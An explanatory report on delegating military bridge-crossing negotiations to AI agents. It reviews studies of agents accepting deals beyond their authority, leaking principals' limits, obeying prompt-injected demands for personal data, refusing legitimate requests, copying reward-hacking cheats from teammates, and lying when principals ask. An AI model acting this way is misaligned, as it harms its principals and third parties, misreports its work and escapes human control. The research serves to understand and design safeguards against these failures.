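With approval, players accepted a much larger share of the agent's assignments. Part of this increase is automatic, because headquarters removed some instructions that players would probably have refused. Fischer and colleagues had also improved the players' phone app, and they warn that differences between the groups may have affected the results. The share of targets rescued stayed almost the same, so approval did not clearly make the teams more successful.

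Headquarters approved 34 of the agent's 45 proposals unchanged and altered the other 11. If B's commander approved the same share of requests and refused the rest, asking about the detour would be better than refusing it at once, as long as the answer came within eight and a half minutes. This comparison leaves out the loan.

Some of the corrections helped. The agent once tried to reassign two players because they had not pressed "accept", although they were already on their way to a target. Headquarters saw this on the map and let them continue. Other corrections did harm. At the start of one game, a member of headquarters called the agent's plan stupid and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud. Two of the assignments had to be cancelled, two players "died", and only one of the three new targets was rescued.

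Headquarters also approved some plans quickly and without discussion, which led to unnecessary changes of partner. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to complacency, since people who see an agent produce one reasonable plan after another tend to stop checking them. They suggest the agent could simulate a human's changes and show the likely consequences before anyone approves them. At the bridge, this would let B's commander see a 27-minute delay before agreeing to the detour.

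## Experiments with language-model agents that bargain for someone

The agents in the military demonstrations and field exercises followed rules that developers had written. In a *language-model agent*, a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude makes the decisions, and the principal can state the mandate in ordinary English. B's commander could therefore tell the agent why the engineers must be on time as well as how long they may wait. But a language model can send a forbidden message even when its instructions prohibit it, whereas a KAoS guard would block the message.

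### Staying within the mandate

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) used SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which scores loyalty and obedience separately, to measure how often this happens. The agent negotiates for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. It may accept good terms on its own, must never accept terms below the person's limit, and must ask before accepting anything in between. In 30 per cent of the situations, the person tightens the limit partway through. In 10 per cent of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

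A fixed program plays the other side, so every model faces the same opponent. The program improves its offers when the agent presents good evidence. If the agent reveals its limit, the program offers that amount and no more. An agent succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without accepting terms below its limit, exceeding its authority or disclosing a secret.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) released in 2025 and 2026. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for the two weakest, Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3.5-30B, to 75 per cent for Google's Gemma 4 26B. A simple rule-based agent, written with some knowledge of how the test works, reached 92 per cent.

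| Breach | Lowest rate for any model | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms below the principal's limit (loyalty) | 1% | 26% |
| Making a deal that required approval, or sharing a protected document, without asking (authority) | 2% | 23% |
| Telling the other side the principal's limit (confidentiality) | 2% | 80% |

Across all models, 48 per cent of the agreements involved at least one breach, and even for the best model the figure was 18 per cent. Models that closed more deals also tended to succeed more often, so a commander could use the deal rate as a rough guide when choosing a model, although it does not measure any of the duties.

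Of the agreements that agents reached after the person had tightened the limit, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one. If B's commander heard about C at 9:55 and cut the permitted delay, B's agent might still agree to a delay that had been acceptable five minutes earlier.

In Liu's test, asking the principal uses one of the agent's ten turns and always brings an immediate answer. At the bridge, asking loses the two columns 48 points, so an agent with orders to avoid delay would have a stronger reason not to ask. The test may therefore understate how often agents would breach their authority at the bridge. On the other hand, Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many of the tested models can do before they answer. The results for small models are still relevant, because a column without a reliable radio link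 may have to carry its model in a vehicle.

Stronger models seldom accept a plainly bad deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts, with orders to refuse any that would lose money. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the three top models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never made a contract that lost money for either side. The rate of loss-making contracts was 36 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. These were the only two of the nine that do not reason before answering.

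Buyers accepted losses more often than sellers did. A seller only had to check that the payment covered its costs, while a buyer had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. An agent can check the ten-minute limit as easily as a seller could check its costs, but it has to estimate how much a delay harms another unit. It could therefore respect the limit every time and still misjudge the harm.

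A commander can leave the easy checks to ordinary program code instead of the model. Liu added such code to one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check every binding step before it took effect. This removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, much as a KAoS policy would. It did not significantly raise the model's overall success, because the code did not check the agent's messages and the agent still disclosed information it should have kept private.

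### Keeping secrets from a partner

All but one of Liu's models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. In one case, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. Gemma 4 26B, bargaining for the customer, asked for $165, then added that its client would file a complaint unless the company agreed to at least $145. The two sides settled at $145.

To measure the effect of such a remark, Liu inserted a sentence disclosing the limit into the agent's first message. In negotiations that still ended in a deal, two models lost about 30% of the best gain a careful agent could have achieved. This is close to a worst case because the fixed program fully exploits every disclosed limit, which language models often fail to do.

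B's agent could weaken its position in the same way by telling A's agent that the engineers would take the detour for anything worth 15 points. A could then shorten the loan of the carrier until it was worth barely more than that.

The other side can also plant instructions in its messages, a tactic known as *prompt injection*. In Liu's test, one message used a fake compliance check to demand a passport number and home address, and Gemma 4 12B supplied both. Agents that received planted instructions obeyed them in 5 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. False urgency and invented legal limits had no significant effect. Even an honest partner could pass on planted instructions if an enemy had tampered with its agent.

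In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested six kinds of failure, some harder than others to detect with simple checks. Their cases are civilian, but each failure has a counterpart at the bridge.

| Failure | How it might look at the bridge |
|---|---|
| Leaking | B's agent tells A's agent how much delay it may accept. |
| Caving in | It gives up the crossing because A's agent threatens to end the talks. |
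| Signalling | It describes the engineers as flexible this morning, without naming a figure. |
| Leaking in a document | It keeps the limit out of the talks but puts it in a movement report that both columns receive. |
| Exposing a third party | It tells A about C's confidential plans. |
| Refusing too much | It will not give B's own staff a summary of A's offers. |

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 cases under three sets of instructions, and repeated everything five times. A language model played the other party, and two more judged the results. Nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, failed in fewer than 20 per cent of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46 per cent, GPT-5-mini in 54, GPT-5 (2025) in 71 and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.

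The last three models rarely leaked anything. They failed because they refused legitimate requests in 67 per cent of their runs, compared with 14 per cent for the nine better models. Li and Shi did not test the same models on ordinary tasks without a second party, so the three may just be cautious in general. At the bridge, an agent that refused to give A's agent the engineers' arrival time could delay both columns, just as one that bargained too hard could.

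Li and Shi then wrote seven rules for the agent's instructions, including one to treat the other party as a stranger and its credentials and claims of urgency as tactics. In single runs, the rules reduced failures in four of the nine better models, increased them in four and made no difference in one. The other four models all did worse with the rules. Liu tried the same rules on Qwen3.5-9B, which then committed fewer breaches but reached a deal in 26 per cent of the scenarios, down from 59 per cent.

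That advice may suit someone selling a used car, but it works badly at the bridge, where a claim of urgency such as "we have wounded who cannot wait" should decide who crosses first if it is true. Partners would do better with an agent that can check such a claim, for example against the medical column's own reports to headquarters.

The rules could also make an agent mistake its principal for the opponent. Li and Shi tested for this error in 12 cases, and the agent refused its own principal in nine of them. Labeling each message with its sender reduced the refusals to three. Military networks already authenticate senders, so a force could probably generate such labels automatically.

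### Training an agent to be loyal

Li and Shi argue that leaks and refusals trade off against each other, because none of the methods they tried brought both close to zero. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tried a different kind of training on three small models. The model writes several replies to the same message. A second model, which has not seen the principal's private facts, tries to work them out from each reply. A third model then scores how much the second one recovered and how far the reply advanced the principal's task. The reward is

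*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*,

where *U* is progress on the task and *L* is the share of private information recovered, with more weight on the more damaging facts. Training makes replies with a higher reward more likely.

The models were also trained to make decisions from material that mixed genuine evidence with fabricated endorsements and false urgency. They were rewarded for choosing the option that the genuine evidence supported and for citing that evidence. The table shows scores before and after training, with two commercial models from 2026 for comparison.

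| Model | Private information recovered | Progress on the task | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin 8B | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11% | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19% | 65% | 84% |

False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1 per cent of the replies that Huang and colleagues sampled, with similar rates before and after training, so the models did not improve by lying more. Most of the improvement remained when a different model played the opponent. Qwen3-4B, the only model they retested on mathematics and story comprehension, did slightly better after training than before.

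However, the trained Qwen3-4B made fewer correct decisions (66 per cent) than the untrained version did when its instructions told it to think about loyalty first (73 per cent). Models trained on both secrecy and manipulation did worse at each than models trained on only one. The trained models also gave fewer reasons for their decisions, and between 15 and 23 per cent of their replies contained only one reason. A commander who reviewed a bargain afterwards would therefore have less information about why the agent made it.

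On Li and Shi's own test, the trained Qwen3-4B refused 11 per cent of legitimate requests, down from 42 per cent before training. It also leaked slightly less, so fewer refusals need not mean more leaks, but it still leaked in about one case in ten.

Huang and colleagues left out situations in which a law or an institution requires disclosure, but partners may well have such duties. For example, a brigade could order its agents to report any agreement that would make a third unit late. These results give no evidence that a model trained to be discreet would comply.

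### Who gets the better terms

Two commanders could write equally good mandates and still get unequal results because they use different models. In Liang and Xu's contract negotiations, a buyer who knew whether demand was high or low bargained with a seller who didn't. All the models received the same kind of instructions, but when they bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the joint profit was 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's.

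The results changed when top models from different companies bargained with each other. Gemini 3 Pro took 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent as a seller. Liang and Xu could not tell which part of each company's training produced these differences. A commander who had tested an agent only against a copy of itself would not have discovered them.

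People may not notice when their agent is doing badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. The company gave each agent $100 to spend, and the agents never went back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran the same market four times at once. Only one run led to real exchanges, and everyone in it had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one pair of trades between the same two people, a broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

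Yet the employees rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these trial runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and nobody had to carry out the unequal deals. Still, B's commander could just as easily be content with a two-hour loan of the carrier when a better agent would have got four hours.

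A competition in which every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, suggests that instructions also matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Each agent negotiated with all the others in the roles of buyer and seller, landlord and tenant, and recruiter and candidate. An early count was about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu give a later total of 182,812.

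Vaccaro and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.5, to score how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents reached agreement more often but got less for themselves when they did, while dominant agents got more. In negotiations over several issues, the extra agreements outweighed the poorer terms, so warm agents earned more overall. Warmth may not be the whole cause, because people who write friendly instructions may also write better ones in other respects.

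Warmth could be a sensible choice for two columns that together lose 65 points if the talks fail. If it raised the chance of a deal from 80 to 95 per cent but reduced B's gain from a deal from 32.5 points to 30, B's average gain would still rise from 26 points to 28.5.

### From prices to crossings

A badly negotiated sale price does not make the buyer and seller poorer as a pair, because any extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer. At the bridge, sending the wrong column first lowers the two columns' combined total by 45 points. The price differences in Project Deal are therefore weak evidence about whether agents would send the right column first.

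Liang and Xu's contracts are closer to route negotiation, because the two sides also have to agree on a quantity, and a wrong quantity reduces their joint profit. The top models achieved 98.9 per cent of the maximum. But their instructions contained all the figures and payoff formulas, and only the level of demand was private. An order such as "Reach the site before C needs you" contains no formula, so an agent would have to work out for itself how many points to deduct for a late arrival.

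The same study also provides the best evidence here on how delay reduces profit. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, while ideal players would need 1.25. The profit shrank each round, and the models ended up with 66 per cent of the maximum, compared with 96 per cent for ideal players. The top models were slower than the weakest ones. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds and kept only 51 per cent, even though its contracts were nearly perfect apart from the delay.

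The effect of the extra rounds at the bridge depends on how long each round takes. If a round takes ten seconds, the extra rounds lose the columns about 1 point. If a commander has to approve every offer and takes 12 minutes each time, the extra rounds take 21 minutes and lose 83 points, more than the deal could gain. Slow bargaining is therefore a much more serious fault in agents that need approval for each offer than in agents that negotiate alone. However, no one in the experiment actually waited. The delay was a number in the instructions, and the models might behave differently if they had to estimate it from events on the road.

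The models also divided the profit more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer lost much more from waiting than the seller did, ideal players would have given the buyer 13 per cent of the profit, but the models gave it 40. If agents negotiating routes did the same, the medical column would keep more of the joint gain than Rubinstein's model suggests, despite its higher losses from waiting.

Liang and Xu point out that a principal can set the agent's patience to something other than the real cost of delay. The two sides' stated patience explained only about 14 per cent of the total variation in how they divided the profit, but that was most of what the experiment could explain. A's commander might therefore be tempted to have the agent bargain as if the wounded could wait. This would be an ordinary tactic between companies, but between partners it would hide the urgency that both need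 to consider when choosing the right order, and B's agent might then insist on crossing first.

Better bargaining cannot make up for missing information. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The agents traded well but knew too little about their owners, which was the main reason the results fell short. In Project Deal, one agent had bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

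B's agent has the same weakness with regard to C. A stronger model might check whether anyone is waiting for the engineers, but none of these experiments tested that. They measured what the negotiating parties gained, lost or revealed, and no deal in them could make a third party late.

### Misconduct that spreads between agents

B's commander can test B's agent before sending it out, but has no control over the agents it will meet. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows why testing one agent alone may not be enough. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely produced the answer the test required.

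When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated in this way. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat afterwards gave limited protection against further cheating. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated. Agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission and also learn from the cheat a method that passes the test, in which case a rejection would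 withdraw the permission but leave the method available to copy.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where Vaid had planted one cheater and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

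Something similar could happen to B's agent. Suppose A's agent once won a crossing by exaggerating the number of wounded, and a log that both columns share lists the agreement as accepted. If B's agent reads the log before the next negotiation, it might start to exaggerate too, although it never did so in tests and B's commander has changed nothing. If the ten-minute limit rules out every useful trade, B's agent is also in much the same position as Vaid's programmers, who could not pass the test without breaking a rule. However, all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with no opponent, so the rates do not carry over to bargaining.

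A commander could limit the risk by starting a fresh agent for each negotiation. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39 per cent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when nobody had yet approved the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted. A headquarters that finds a false claim in the shared log would therefore do better to move it to a record that only people can read than to leave it there marked as rejected.

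## Experiments with people who delegate

An agent's honesty also depends on what its commander asks for. Someone who acts through a machine might request things they would be ashamed to do in person, or might think more carefully than they would in the middle of an argument. Experiments support both possibilities. Most participants were civilians who signed up online and played for small sums, so the results are better evidence of how the form of an instruction affects people than of what officers with wounded soldiers on the road would ask for.

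### Fairer when they decide in advance

In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) compare people who act directly with people who program an agent. The first three of their four experiments used two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 20 lottery tickets, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their own share even after a refusal, so refusing is only a protest. Participants with an agent filled in a form beforehand, and the agent followed it exactly.

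The fourth experiment was a negotiation over the price, warranty and financing of mobile phones, against a scripted buyer who conceded very little. The prize in each lottery was $30.

| Participants | Measure | Acting directly | Through an agent | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.4 | 7.2 | 2% |
| 198 | Acceptance of unfair offers (2 or 3 tickets) | 62% | 39% | 9% |
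| 300 | Acceptance of unfair offers, repeated | 60% | 45% | 3% |
| 96 | Phone negotiations that ended in a deal | 44% | 23% | 5% |

People who programmed an agent offered slightly more and were less willing to accept unfair offers. De Melo and colleagues count both as fairness, but refusing an unfair offer can mean losing the gains from a deal. Anyone who failed to agree in the phone negotiation got no tickets, and using an agent roughly halved the number of deals. If A's agent offered B only 5 of the 65 points they could gain together, an agent programmed to reject unfair offers might refuse, and the columns would lose all 65.

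The third experiment showed that the effect does not require a machine. One group played without agents but had to state in advance how they would answer every possible offer. They accepted 46 per cent of the unfair offers, almost the same share as people with agents. De Melo and colleagues think planning for every case makes people deliberate and look for a rule they can apply consistently, such as an even split. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, suggests that delegation also works as a commitment, because people cannot change course in anger once the game has begun. On either explanation, the benefit comes from prior control, so a commander who wrote detailed orders for a human negotiator might also benefit.

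The same three researchers found a similar effect in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), a study of 1,225 volunteers. It used a social dilemma, in which each person's interest conflicts with the group's, and framed the choices as decisions about self-driving cars. People cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they made the decisions as drivers, and the effect also appeared in an abstract version without cars. The researchers propose that people pay less attention to a selfish short-term reward when they decide ahead of time.

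De Melo, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a military example in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, a 2019 announcement by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies. The example is whether a drone should gather intelligence for its squad's immediate needs or for the platoon's overall mission. B's commander faces much the same choice between the engineers' convenience and C's operation. But the volunteers knew their choices affected others, and B's commander may not know this.

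The benefit may also disappear when both sides use agents. In the first of the 2018 experiments, participants offered 7.3 tickets to a human and 6.3 to an agent that represented a human. If this difference and the effect of programming add up, people who program an agent to deal with another agent will offer about as much as people who deal with each other directly.

### Cheating through a machine

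The other side can see whether an offer is fair, but it often cannot check a report, such as the number of wounded in a column. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied honesty in reporting in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes earned 25 cents more than someone who told the truth.

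In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program do it. The second study had 801 people, and about half of those offered a program chose to use it. Honesty rates were nearly the same in both studies.

| Instruction in the experiment | Possible equivalent for A's commander | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| None: people reported the rolls themselves | Tell B's commander by radio how many are wounded | 95% |
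| A rule for each number on the die | "Report the figure in the medical log" | about 75% |
| A choice of three sets of example reports | Choose past negotiations for the agent to copy | about 50% |
| A dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Set how hard the agent should push for good terms | about 15% |

The last figure partly reflects how Köbis and colleagues counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so 14 per cent of people choosing at random would have been counted as honest. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

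The researchers had expected examples and goals to encourage cheating, because a person can then profit from a lie without spelling it out. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95 to 75 per cent with explicit rules. Even people who had to write "if the die shows 2, report 6" cheated more often than people who reported for themselves.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, some for human agents and some for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and machines received no more of these requests than humans did. But the machines complied far more often. When the principal wanted the agent to lie as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. Many human agents reported honestly instead, although they earned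 less for it.

A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return, where undeclared income reduced a payment to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating. The models complied with about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. A sergeant whose commander orders a false casualty figure might refuse, and replacing the sergeant with an agent removes that safeguard. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but current ones may refuse more often.

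Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models in the die task. The most effective warning forbade the model to misreport the rolls under any circumstances, and it worked best at the end of the principal's own message.

Commanders can also influence honesty through their choice of agent. In a supplementary study, people who chose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. A commander who picks a model only because it has negotiated good terms could choose a dishonest one without knowing it.

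### Tactics people approve for an agent

Gratch also worked on a study that challenges the idea that people who program agents behave better. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 Americans to imagine an important negotiation, such as buying a house. Half of them expected to negotiate themselves, and the other half to program an agent. They rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this").

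| Type of tactic | Example | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Making an extreme opening demand | 5.2 |
| Withholding information | Hiding the real bottom line | 5.1 |
| Positive emotion | Expressing sympathy for the other side | 4.9 |
| Misrepresentation | Misstating one's goals and interests | 3.7 |
| Negative emotion | Expressing anger to win concessions | 3.4 |

Mell and colleagues combined withholding, misrepresentation and negative emotion into one deception score. People approved of deception slightly more when an agent negotiated for them (4.17) than when they negotiated themselves (3.86). The difference came mainly from inexperienced negotiators. Experienced ones approved about equally in both cases, so a commander who often bargains over roads may be no more willing to deceive through an agent than when speaking over the radio.

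The figures for individual tactics are more relevant to the bridge. People would readily let an agent hide a limit, which does little harm between partners. But "tough bargaining" included giving the impression of being in no hurry, which would hide the medical column's urgency.

In a later experiment, participants set their agent's tactics, spent up to ten minutes negotiating with someone else's agent, and could then revise the settings. Those who had met a tough bargainer became more willing to let their own agent deceive, although the tough bargainer had not deceived them. Whether the bargainer was nice or nasty in tone made no significant difference. If A's agent drives a hard bargain, B's commander may therefore send out a less honest agent next time. Misconduct would then spread through the people who instruct the agents, whereas in Vaid's experiments it spread between agents that read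 each other's work.

### Why the results differ

The form of instruction explains part of the contrast. De Melo and colleagues' participants had to specify an exact offer or a response to every possible offer, so they could not leave the selfish choice to the machine. Köbis and colleagues found the most cheating where people could leave such choices to the machine. But the form of instruction cannot explain everything, because explicit rules also reduced honesty in the die task, and Mell and colleagues' participants approved of deception more for agents even though the list described each tactic plainly.

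The tasks also differ. In the cooperation games, people decide how to treat another player, and an even split is an obvious standard. In the die task, cheating costs only the experimenters a few cents, and thinking carefully about every case may just show people how to earn more. An identifiable victim does not prevent cheating, because people still asked for some evasion in the tax task, where a charity loses money. They asked machines to declare slightly less of their income (83 per cent) than they asked humans to declare (85 per cent).

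Fairness and honesty are also separate. A commander can want an even division of the gain and still let the agent bluff to get it. Someone who refuses a poor offer in the ultimatum game counts as fair, but might well approve of hiding a bottom line from the person who made the offer. The studies' findings may therefore all be correct for what each study measured. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of task and vary the form of instruction in each, which none of these experiments did.

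### Whom observers blame

Some users of the office assistants let their agents refuse requests so that colleagues would attribute the refusal to the software. Experiments give only limited support for this tactic. In the 2026 study *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, people judged unfair offers even less appropriate from a machine acting for someone than from a human. They also found rejecting an unfair offer no more acceptable from a machine than from a human.

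Observers divide blame according to who seems to have made the choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that obtained money by hacking bank accounts. They varied how much the human user had specified, and about 160 people rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the user and the AI each deserved.

| Who chose what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
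|---|---|---|
| The human chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money, and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

The first two rows differ greatly, while the last two are almost identical. Observers apparently cared much more about whether the human had ordered the harmful method than whether the human had set the goal.

Participants also blamed the human less when the story contained more parts. In the version where the AI chose the method, the human's score dropped from 50 to 28 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans. Adding a negligent developer also lowered the human user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. An agreement at the bridge involves two commanders, two agents and probably several developers, so observers might blame each commander very little for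 harm to C.

But these participants were told exactly who had done what. When the cause is unclear, people may hold the human responsible instead. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to consider a mistake by a two-member team that processed bank loans, without showing which member was at fault. People gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that human themselves.

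Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose, and Carro and Lagnado also think perceived autonomy explains much of their results. People might then blame a commander more if the agent keeps no clear record than if its log shows that the agent chose the method. However, Nyilasy and colleagues studied teammates who work together, whereas B's commander may be out of contact when the agents agree.

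Responsibility ratings like these are also an imperfect guide to what people do. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, a 2025 experiment, participants' statements about responsibility did not match how they punished. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a 2026 study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. These findings do not establish whether a commander deserves the blame.

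### Wording the mandate

The results from Köbis and colleagues and from Carro and Lagnado together suggest that a commander who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent may get more dishonesty, and less blame for it, than one who orders the lie outright. If A's commander turns a dial to "best terms" and the agent inflates the number of wounded, observers may mostly blame the agent. A force could remove this bad incentive by not providing such a dial. Köbis and colleagues likewise advise against interfaces that let principals claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions.

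Commanders still need to state goals, because a stated goal can guide an agent in situations that no rule covers. On the experiment's dial, people could move towards profit only by moving away from accuracy. An order such as "Reach the site before C needs you" does not encourage lying in this way. An order can also leave the route and timing open while fixing what the agent may tell its partner, for example "give only the casualty figure in the medical log". Ordinary code could check that figure before the agent sends the message. For claims that code cannot check, headquarters could automatically add a specific ban on false statements to the end of every commander's instructions, the position where such a ban worked best in the experiments.

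B's commander could set the terms of a deal by filling in a form like the one de Melo and colleagues used, with an answer for each likely offer. The commander would then see that a ten-minute limit rules out the detour even when A lends the carrier. Next to each refusal, the form should show what both columns lose if the talks fail, since people who decide in advance tend to reject poor offers that would still leave them better off than no deal. It should also have a space for the commander to list other units that depend on the engineers' arrival.

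## Can orders given beforehand count as control?

Suppose B's commander fills in such a form at 9:00 and is out of radio range at 10:00. The agent then negotiates using orders that are an hour old, and nobody on B's side sees the terms before they take effect. Researchers disagree about whether a commander in that position still has control.

### Two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people can control a machine without supervising it while it operates, provided it meets two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the machine must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, its outcomes must always be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate it. *Meaningful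 human control* (2021) adds that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the machine and its possible effects.

Presence alone satisfies neither condition, since a commander might be able to change the length of the loan but not the order of crossing.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose B's agent may concede 20 minutes. If A's vehicles are carrying wounded, A's agent offers the carrier, and A crosses first. If the vehicles were empty and in no hurry, A's agent would have no reason to offer anything, and B would cross first. The agreement therefore tracks A's urgency. If B's agent could concede only ten minutes, B would cross first however many wounded A carried, so the outcome would not track A's urgency.

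Whether this counts against B's agent depends on whose reasons it ought to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the people who design and deploy the system, which for B's agent means B's side. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes the condition more broadly, as covering the people in the environment where the system operates. If each agent has to track only its own side's reasons, both can meet the condition while A's wounded wait. On the broader reading, B's agent would have to give A's losses as much weight as A's commander does. It would then give up the crossing even if A offered nothing, so it would no longer be negotiating for B's commander.

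Partners can choose something in between, because B's commander also wants A's wounded to reach a doctor. With an order to count A's losses at half their value, B's agent would weigh 30 points for A's wait against 15 for its own detour, and let A cross first even without the carrier.

C's commander neither designed nor deployed the agents, but C's need is a relevant fact, and B's commander has a strong reason to care about it. So an agent that accepts the detour without any information about C fails the tracking condition even on the narrow reading. The ten-minute limit protects C, but it doesn't track C's need either, because B's agent would still refuse the detour on a day when nobody was waiting for the engineers.

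Failures of this kind are easy to miss when the machine handles the details well. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. B's agent could likewise pick the best detour and get a good price for it, and still defeat the purpose of the journey.

Tracing is harder with two commanders. B's commander may know B's agent will concede 20 minutes, and A's commander may know A's agent always asks for the crossing, but both may fail to realise that these settings together send the engineers on the detour every time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that tracing has to cover outcomes to which several people and simpler subsystems contribute. In one brigade, a staff officer could run the two agents against each other beforehand to see how they behave together, but in a coalition, perhaps nobody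 has permission to see both sets of orders.

### Dividing decisions between people and machines

Van Diggelen and colleagues have a stricter rule, under which humans must make every decision that affects human values and machines may only carry those decisions out. Before a drone takes off, its operator can follow the rule by forbidding low flight over civilians.

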